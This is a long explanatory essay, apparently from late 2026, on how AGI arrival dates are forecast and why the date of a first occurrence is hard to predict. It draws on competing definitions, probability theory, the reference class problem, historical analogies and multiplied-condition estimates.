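# When artificial general intelligence will arrive, and why the date of a first occurrence is hard to forecast

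## What a forecast of AGI predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Unlike a pocket calculator, which beats everyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else, an AGI would write, calculate, program, plan and manage in any profession. Researchers have wanted such a machine since the field of AI began at Dartmouth in 1956, but the term came into use later. The journalist Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s, a lean period for AI, a small group of researchers rallied around the term, and others considered them cranks. By 2026, AGI had become the stated goal of companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and a great deal of money and policy depended on when it would arrive.

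### Reading a timeline

Forecasters usually answer that question with a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date when an AI first reaches a stated milestone. For example, a forecaster at the end of 2026 might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by 2036, a 75% chance by 2060, and a 10% chance of never arriving.

The 25% date, 2030, means a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives within four years, which is high enough to matter to anyone whom an early arrival would hurt. The 50% date, 2036, is the median, by which AGI is as likely to have arrived as not. This forecaster's most likely years come before the median, though newspapers tend to report the median as the year in which someone "expects" AGI. The forecast assigns 25 percentage points to the four years to 2030, about six a year, another 25 to the next six years, about four a year, and 25 more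 to the twenty-four years after that, about one a year. The remaining 25 points are split between 15 for an arrival after the 75% date, 2060, and 10 for never.

Because nobody can average 2036 with "never", those 10 points lead forecasters to quote medians and quartiles instead of a mean. They also create two medians, one over all possible futures and one over only those in which AGI arrives. The forecaster reaches the second at a cumulative probability of 45%, around 2035. The gap between the two medians grows with the probability of "never". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050. Over all possible futures, that is roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

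The probability assigned to AGI never arriving is a matter of judgment. Tom Davidson, in a forecasting report for the funder Open Philanthropy, started with a 10% probability that AGI is impossible in his central case and 20% in his most conservative one. He describes all his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances. AGI can arrive for the first time at most once, so its arrival in 2031 would not show that a forecast of a 25% chance by 2030 had been mistaken.

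### Four definitions

A distribution also needs a milestone, and forecasters have chosen very different ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts rather than a single threshold. Forecasts often use four of these concepts: Davidson's definition, the expert panel's, the one on the forecasting site Metaculus, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a milestone from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The prediction market Manifold reproduces the full Metaculus wording in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

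| Definition | Standard | Tasks | Limit on cost | Date that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | As good as any human | Virtually any cognitive task | No more than a human would cost | Development |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Better than the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Running cost at most five times that of human labor | The year most panelists agree that a commercially available system qualifies |
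| Metaculus, as copied by Manifold | Pass marks on four tests | Conversation, model-building, exam questions, programming | None | First public description of the system and its abilities |
| TED-AI, AI Futures Project | At least as good as top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, which the modelers translate as 95% of US remote jobs | A ceiling on computing power, not on money | First existence |

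Davidson's and the AI Futures Project's definitions require about the same skill but differ on cost. The AI Futures Project's TED-AI gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and it only has to be able to do any tenth of the jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. A machine could pass that test while costing more than the people it replaced, and Davidson would not yet count it.

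The panel's definition is looser about skill, since it lets humans keep a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but it is strict about breadth, because every occupation must meet that threshold. A footnote to the same survey write-up gives a different definition, which requires top human performance on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks and sets no cost limit. Small changes like this can shift forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the automation of all labor was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

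Metaculus chose four conditions that a judge can check. The system must pass a two-hour conversation, with text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions. It must average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with no subject under 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. A single unified system must do all of this and be able, for instance, to report on its progress while it builds the car. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, finds the list too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, and too weak in another, because nothing on it requires long stretches of independent work or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions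 and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### Earlier and narrower milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has mostly stopped using the term AGI and instead forecasts dates for a series of narrower events. One is the arrival of the Automated Coder (AC), which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the group's model, an AC working alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, gets as much done as the human programmers would without any AI.

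The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) comes next. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Besides programming skill, a SAR needs what the group calls research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

The order follows almost entirely from the definitions. A SAR is by definition also an AC. A TED-AI could do a SAR's work because AI research is a cognitive task, but a SAR might be very bad at other cognitive tasks, such as conveyancing.

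Forecasters can disagree even when they share a precise definition. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published that August, gives separate distributions for the AC. Eli Lifland gave it a 10% chance by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was forecasting the same milestone and had access to the same model, reached 90% by April 2030, forty years before Lifland, although their medians were only about two years apart.

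### A prover of theorems that cannot run an office

An AI system could prove famous theorems and still be unreliable when left for weeks with ordinary office work, such as half-finished spreadsheets and contradictory emails. Real systems come close to this. In November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Two months earlier OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the company's figures, which show Astra scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two tests of practical work by AI agents. Percentages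 from different tests have no common scale, and the society gives no human scores for comparison, so the gap suggests that Astra's abilities are uneven but doesn't show how uneven they are.

Davidson would not call the theorem-prover AGI, because office work is a cognitive task and people do it better. The expert panel's definition also excludes it, because the system must meet the standard in every occupation and mathematics is only one. It falls further short of TED-AI, since many remote jobs consist of this kind of messy office work. Its theorems would not count towards Metaculus's criteria, but it might well meet them, because the longest tasks are a two-hour conversation and assembling a toy car.

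Definitions of AGI also differ on whether a single system must have all the required abilities. An internal OpenAI model more capable than Astra produced the company's September 2026 proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread over several systems are not the abilities of any one of them. Metaculus also requires a unified system, while Davidson's wording, "computer program(s)", leaves room for a collection.

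### Whether there is a first time

Some researchers doubt that AGI will have an arrival date, because they expect it to come gradually. Sarma and colleagues describe a scoring system, by Dan Hendrycks and others, that divides general intelligence into ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. The human level is just another score on such a scale, and Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI, told Musser that this level is "an arbitrary point".

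Others say that AGI has already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist at the University of California San Diego, argues that it does. Its central claim, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, is that today's systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" when the comparisons are fair and free of bias toward the human way of doing things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates AGI even earlier, to the first large language models. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, and that those models were already general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things.

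Executives have also said that AGI has arrived. At Astra's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He did not apply the definition in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, set beside the announcement. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as proof that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. It was his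 second such declaration that year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Some people who use these systems are not persuaded. Goertzel finds that Astra only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a human reads and would not need the entire internet.

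Much of this disagreement is about definition. The San Diego academics could accept every one of Astra's scores and still put TED-AI in the 2030s, since "generally intelligent" and "better than the top experts at virtually everything" are different standards. A forecast needs a threshold fixed in advance. Otherwise, speakers can declare AGI whenever they feel satisfied, as Huang did twice in a year. Gradual progress can still cross a threshold on a particular day, just as a growing child passes 150 centimeters on a particular day even if the family only notices at the next measurement. On Metaculus, judges may decide afterwards that a system qualified, and AGI is then dated to that system's first public description. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on the November forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly holds that AI self-improvement will have no exact starting minute, but that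 marking a point is still useful.

Forecasting platforms have to define AGI by conditions that someone can verify. Sarma and colleagues argue that these conditions are narrower than the idea of AGI and easier to meet, and so are likely to make the forecast dates earlier.

### Building, releasing and using

Even under a fixed definition, AGI could have three dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may therefore both be right. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within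 two months, so the delay with electricity is a weak guide to the delay with AGI.

Companies already build models some time before they release them. OpenAI held Astra back for extra safety testing, then gave it to a limited set of organizations before its paying customers, and the stronger model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was still internal. If a company built an AGI and kept it in-house, the TED-AI milestone would be dated to the day the system first worked. The Metaculus date would come only once the system was publicly described, and the expert panel's only once there was a commercial product and a majority of panelists said the milestone had been met.

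### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stated in their August 2026 update that their dates were conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. The dates therefore apply only if no government, company or treaty slows development, and the forecast does not include an estimate of how likely that is.

Converting such a figure into an ordinary forecast also requires the chance that someone deliberately slows development, and the chance that the AC still arrives by the same date if they do. Suppose a forecaster gives the AC a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 at full speed and a 20% chance if someone slows development, and thinks a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. The full-speed median therefore falls before 2030 and the overall median after it, even though both reflect the same view of the technology.

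*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's November update, assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which seems a little weaker because it leaves room for minor delays. The same post urges the industry to pause. If the industry did, the forecast would no longer apply, and nobody could score it as right or wrong. In early December 2026, the Metaculus page for *When will the first general AI system be devised* gave an estimate of 15 April 2030, with no such condition. That estimate has to allow for pauses, wars and a collapse in funding, so it is not directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates, which forecast what could happen if nobody slowed down.

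## Why a first occurrence is hard to forecast

An insurer can price a driver's risk of an accident because thousands of similar drivers have already had accidents or avoided them. Nobody has ever built an AGI, so there are no such records to consult about the date of the first one. Some critics conclude that a figure like "25% by 2030" has no basis at all. Their argument from novelty has two premises and a conclusion:

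1. Only a record of similar events can justify a probability.
2. The first AGI has no similar events.
3. So nothing can justify a probability for its date.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (Knight, 1921) gives the classic statement of the idea that probabilities need a record of past cases. Knight, an economist, used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. But he acknowledged that uniqueness does not matter if someone can calculate the odds anyway. He also acknowledged that a person making a single decision expresses an opinion as a fraction, the number of successes in a number of trials, and treats it like any other probability.

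The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, made a similar argument against forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. They accept two kinds of support for a probability: a record of past events, or a theory good enough to calculate from. Astronomers have both for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate from these to the rare large ones, and can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. A forecaster with neither is, in their view, only guessing. They object to governments basing policy on such guesses, but not to forecasting as research or for private decisions. Their argument is about extinction, but a forecast of AGI's date also lacks a direct record and a settled theory.

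### Probability without a record

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the subjective view of probability in the 1920s and 1930s. On this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which shows in the bets they would consider fair. The only strict requirement is that these degrees of belief be coherent. A forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 but a 20% chance by 2035 is incoherent. They would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AGI arrives by 2030, and accept 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it arrives by 2035. A trader who takes the other side of both deals gains at least 10 cents, because any arrival that pays out on the 2030 ticket also pays out on the 2035 one.

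Coherence rules out very little, since someone certain that AGI will arrive next March and someone certain that it never will can both be coherent. Defenders of subjective forecasts therefore also score forecasters on related questions that resolve sooner. One such measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which a group of forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025, giving the forecast a Brier score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. A forecast of 30% would have scored 0.49. One question is weak evidence of a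 forecaster's skill, but a few dozen can start to show who understands the pace of AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasters' past scores can show whether to trust their forecasts of a first occurrence. Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Nobody would believe an election forecaster with a superb record who predicted that aliens would land within a year. Scores also barely change when a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is just as good but reports 1% for anything less likely than that. Under the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance that the first forecaster scores better.

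That is a serious problem for extinction forecasts, where the dispute may be between 1% and one in a million. It hardly affects forecasts of AGI, where people argue over 25% or 60% by some year. The doubt about carrying skill over is harder to answer. A mathematics contest has more to do with AGI than elections have to do with aliens, but it is still a much narrower thing, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. (Calibration means that events given a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time.)

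So a probability can be meaningful, and partly testable, without a record of the same event. Molly Hickman of Metaculus argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that probabilities for unique events are useful in general and can be useful for policy. But a forecaster still needs a reason to say 25% rather than 5%. Devanesan makes this point about medicine in *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023). Some philosophers hoped to avoid the old difficulties by treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief, but this leaves open which facts should constrain the belief, and that question leads to the reference class problem.

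### Too many comparisons

Suppose a 19-year-old drives an old hatchback around a quiet village. An insurer who groups this driver with other teenagers will expect a high rate of accidents, but one who uses the village's drivers may expect a low rate. Narrower groups seem fairer but have fewer members, and the group of drivers exactly like this one in every respect has only one. Every event, including tomorrow's weather, is unique if described in enough detail. So being unique doesn't by itself make the first AGI different from things that people forecast well.

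Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a rate within some class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of every other leading interpretation of probability face it as well. A subjectivist who requires only coherence can avoid the problem, but coherence alone doesn't explain why anyone should let the resulting numbers guide them. Adding a rule that would make the numbers a better guide, such as matching beliefs to known frequencies, again raises the question of which class to take the frequencies from.

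Hájek's own answer is to treat probability as always relative to something. The young driver has one probability of an accident given that the driver is a teenager and another given that the driver lives in the village, and the two do not conflict. This removes the puzzle of which one is the driver's true probability. But it doesn't settle what premium the insurer should charge, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

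AGI belongs to many classes too. It is a technology that well-funded people are trying to build, a famous unsolved scientific problem, a further step in seventy years of computing, and perhaps an economic upheaval on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Each class suggests a different rate of success, and Davidson used several in his report for Open Philanthropy. The choice can change the estimate greatly. Freitas Groff (2023) studied a related question, whether AGI will cause human extinction by 2070, and his starting probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 depending on which classes he used and how he combined them.

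The arrival of AGI can be compared with earlier events. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, which had no precedent but could be compared with other failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency. They consider extinction by AI far more unusual, and they may be right, but the arrival of a new technology is more ordinary, and history offers many dated examples. Because these comparisons are imperfect and imply different dates for AGI, forecasters have reason to give a wide distribution, rather than none, and to distrust anyone who relies on a single class.

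An insurer can also learn which reference classes work by checking them against thousands of claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) argues that making many predictions at once helps in this way, and that statistical tools can then keep the problem small. The same tools can't solve it for an individual case, such as the first AGI. The date of the first AGI could confirm a forecaster's choice of class only after AGI had arrived, when the forecast would no longer be useful.

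### Popper on future knowledge

Karl Popper's objection to historical prediction would apply even if everyone agreed on a reference class. In the 1957 version, which McDonough (2021) sets out in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He concluded that there can be no theoretical history to match theoretical physics, and that doctrines claiming to have found history's laws, such as Marx's, fail. His central thought was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could state next year's discovery in full would already have made it. McDonough's example is Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the farming knowledge of his day and could not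 have known what later generations would learn about growing food.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper separated conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen", from unconditional prophecies that Y will happen. He allowed that economists, for example, could make conditional predictions. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, but human society is none of these. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

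This mainly concerns the content of discoveries, so it does not necessarily rule out forecasting a date. In 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, someone could have bet on a proof by 2030 without knowing how it would go, and would have won in November 2026. Similarly, someone can forecast that AGI will arrive by some year without describing the machine.

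Popper's argument does, however, rule out one good way to estimate the date. A builder estimates when a house will be finished by listing the remaining jobs and adding up the time each will take. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2017) argues that doing the same for AGI would require knowing which pieces are missing and how hard they are to get, and that people are unlikely to know this until they have them all. Without such a list, forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how often comparable problems get solved and how fast funding and computing power are growing. Popper's argument is much weaker if AGI needs no new ideas, only larger versions of existing systems.

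A forecast can also affect the event it predicts. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would fall and change their practices to prevent it. A forecast of early AGI can likewise move the date by attracting investors or provoking a government into slowing the work down.

### Flight, fission, fusion and the Moon

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years away. Few people alive knew more about the problem, but the brothers had just tested a glider whose wings gave much less lift than they had expected from the published tables. They built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of about two hundred wing shapes, and made their first powered flight on 17 December 1903. Wilbur told a French audience in 1908 that the mistake had made him distrust himself and avoid all predictions.

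Physicists with the same facts disagreed about nuclear energy. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Yudkowsky points out that physicists then had to split atoms laboriously, by bombarding them with other particles. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read a report of the speech and soon realized that if an atom struck by one neutron gave off two, those two could strike further atoms and the reaction would sustain itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would behave like this. Neither man could have given a sensible date for nuclear power, because it depended on the splitting of uranium, which was only discovered at the end of 1938.

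Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the first reactor, was still doubtful in 1939. Yudkowsky reports that Fermi was 90% confident a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Szilard later recalled that Fermi had given it a ten percent chance in the same exchange, which sounds more reasonable because events with a ten percent chance should happen one time in ten. Fermi could then measure how many further fissions each fission caused on average, which must be at least one for a chain reaction to keep going. His team's first trial assembly of uranium and graphite, in 1941, implied a figure of about 0.87 even for a pile of unlimited size. By December 1942, nine years after nuclear energy was dismissed as moonshine, he had purer materials and could work out in advance which layer of graphite bricks would take the Chicago pile past 1, and that layer did so on 2 December.

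Researchers knew the threshold for controlled fusion decades before any experiment reached it. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how dense a hot fuel must be, and how long it must hold its heat, to release more energy than it takes to keep the reaction going. That same year the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted controlled fusion energy within two decades. Experimenters could measure their progress towards Lawson's threshold, and between the late 1960s and the late 1990s the best machines improved more than a thousandfold on a measure derived from it. But the hot fuel proved unstable in ways nobody had expected, and money ran short. A 1976 US government plan gave different dates for a demonstration reactor at different budgets, and at the lowest budget one might never be built. Later funding was around that level or below.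 In December 2022, 67 years after Bhabha's prediction, a laser experiment in California finally released more fusion energy (3.15 megajoules) than the laser light delivered (2.05 megajoules), although the lasers drew about a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

When President Kennedy promised in May 1961 to land a man on the Moon before the decade was out, the United States had fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight. But its engineers knew the distance, the speeds and roughly how much a rocket would have to lift, since the physics was Newton's. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. Vice President Johnson had told Kennedy in April 1961 that the country could conceivably get there first by 1966 or 1967, so the landing was a little late by his estimate. Kennedy's date was also a deadline that the government funded, and at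 its peak NASA took more than 4% of federal spending. The Soviet Union knew the same physics, but its Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights.

Fermi, the fusion researchers and NASA's engineers could all say how far they still had to go, because they knew what they had to reach. Wright in 1901 and Rutherford in 1933 could only judge from how hard the work felt. But knowing the threshold doesn't guarantee an accurate date, as fusion shows, because researchers can meet unforeseen obstacles and governments can stop funding the work. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and they leave out every invention that people predicted but never achieved. They do show that experts can err in both directions. Yudkowsky uses flight and fission to show that experts can think a breakthrough is decades away when it is only a few years off, but Bhabha erred just as badly the other way.

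### Whether anyone will sound the alarm

Yudkowsky argues that forecasters will get no clear sign that AGI is close. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had groups of three students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. People saw that the others looked calm and stayed calm themselves. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but people can leave without looking foolish because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

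On this argument, there will be signs that AGI is close, but no signal that everyone accepts. When a machine achieves something impressive, observers can always conclude that the task was easier than they had thought. Many did so in 1997, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, and they had good reason, because its methods did not carry over to much else. Most researchers also judge how far away AGI is by what they themselves know how to build, but the date depends on whoever knows the most. Work at the frontier also always feels hard to the people doing it, even when progress is fast. Yudkowsky estimated that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks in 2012.

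He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another tentatively suggested a score of 80% or more on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, results on that test jumped to as much as 70%, which was still below the predicted limit but probably closer to it than the researcher had expected.

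None of this implies that AGI is near. Yudkowsky notes that people sixty years earlier also said it was "fifty years" away, and they were right that it was far off. One reader of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is always 20 rolls, even after a hundred failures or just before the roll that succeeds, so a forecaster can have exactly the right probabilities and still be surprised. The comparison assumes that nothing measurable changes between rolls, which was roughly true for Wright in 1901 but certainly not for Fermi in late 1942.

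Yudkowsky expected that shortly before AGI, respected skeptics would still be objecting that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation. By 2026 those objections were out of date, but OpenAI's president and some of the researchers who first took up the term AGI disagreed even about whether it had already arrived. Williams, who describes himself as broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, wrote in the week of the Riemann proof that believers in imminent superintelligence were right about the direction of AI. He thought skeptics could still reasonably dispute its speed and scale, and the date of AGI depends on both.

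The social part of the argument has held up less well. Yudkowsky thought fear of looking foolish would keep people from saying AGI was close until very near its arrival, but by 2026 the heads of leading companies were saying so in public. Their statements will fit his account if AGI arrives within a few years, since he allowed for people speaking more openly near the end, but will look like a false alarm if it takes another thirty. Nobody in 2026 can tell which will happen, much as he predicted.

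Sarma and colleagues propose agreeing beforehand on signs that would require planners who assume a late arrival to revisit that assumption. Two examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. People could still argue over what counts as "substantially", and Yudkowsky expected that any two proposals for an alarm would name different signs. But a government can commit itself to such a trigger without first persuading everyone else that AGI is near.

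## The unknown conditions for a first AGI

Nobody can name a set of conditions that would certainly be enough to produce AGI. AI researchers agree that it needs a good deal of computing power but disagree about whether it needs new ideas. A fire, by contrast, needs fuel, oxygen and heat. Each is necessary and together they are sufficient, so someone who can't get a campfire going can work out what is missing. Fusion researchers have had a similar list since 1955, though they still got the date wrong.

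### The slowest condition on the fastest route

Suppose one route to AGI needs better chips, which arrive in 2028, more power stations, which arrive in 2030, and a new method for learning on the job, which arrives in 2033. AGI then arrives by this route in 2033. Suppose engineers could also build AGI by copying the structure of a human brain, but the last thing they need for that arrives in 2040. The first AGI still arrives in 2033. A route is complete only when its last condition is met, so an extra condition can only delay it. The first AGI comes from whichever route is completed first, so the discovery of another route can only bring the date forward.

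The same structure applies when forecasters have probabilities instead of dates. If a route needs three independent conditions, and each has a 50% chance of being met by 2030, the chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If there is a second, independent route of the same kind, the chance that neither route is complete by 2030 is 0.875 × 0.875, or about 77%, so the chance of AGI by 2030 rises to about 23%.

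These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence. If all three conditions on a route depend entirely on whether investors keep paying, they will be met together or not at all. The route then has a 50% chance, four times as high as before, even though none of the individual probabilities has changed. A forecaster can therefore judge every condition well and still get the total badly wrong.

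### Ten conditions for 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known attempt to estimate the chance of AGI by multiplying the probabilities of separate conditions. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an essay contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work, including manual work, for less than $25 an hour, and that companies have already deployed at scale. They estimated the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones had been met.

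| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% |
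| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Multiplying the probabilities of ten conditions gives 35% if each is 90% likely, and 11% if each is 80% likely. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method like theirs is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they discuss two ways it could be unfair.

One problem is that people may write down ordinary probabilities where the method needs conditional ones. The 46% for chips and electricity, for example, should be the probability in a world that already has cheap AGI and good robots, where investors would be desperate to build factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did adjust for this. They assumed far faster construction than in 2023, and also a higher risk of war, because a country that saw a rival invent AGI might attack. But the adjustment is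 hard to get right when meeting one condition makes another easier to meet. An AGI that was still too expensive for most work could design chips and robots, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that this would speed things up much, since chips are approaching physical limits on energy efficiency. If the ten figures were ordinary probabilities, and the conditions were as closely linked as possible, the probability of meeting all ten could be as high as the lowest figure, 16%.

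The other possible flaw is that the steps leave out a route to AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that their steps are generic enough to cover almost any design, but the requirement to learn faster than humans seems less generic than that. A system that took eight years to learn the law could then be copied a million times, so it wouldn't need to learn faster than humans if the algorithms came early enough.

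Davidson tried something similar in his Open Philanthropy report. One version of his model treats AGI as several goals that researchers must all achieve. This lowered the probability of AGI in the first decades of research but hardly changed the probability of AGI by 2036, because Davidson made no assumption about how many of the goals researchers had already achieved by 2020. Requiring several goals lowers the probability much less if some of them may already have been achieved.

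The definition is also much of the reason the estimate is as low as 0.4%. A forecaster who asks only when the first AGI will exist, at any price, can drop the robots, the mass production and the $25 limit. The forecaster can also drop most of the derailments, since Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that AGI itself would provoke much of the regulation and war. That leaves the first two rows, whose probabilities multiply to 24%.

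By late 2026, the conditions in those two rows looked more likely to be met than they had in 2023. AI systems had learned to program and to help prove famous theorems within a few years, without a human-length apprenticeship, though they were still unreliable at ordinary office work. Companies were building giant data centers, which helped with the supply of chips and electricity, but robotics still lagged. The running cost of an AGI is hard to judge until a system can do the whole job. The 16% estimate for that condition also depends on a very high estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Other forecasters have used figures a hundred thousand times lower, which would remove most of the expected shortage of cheap hardware.

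### Six estimates from biology

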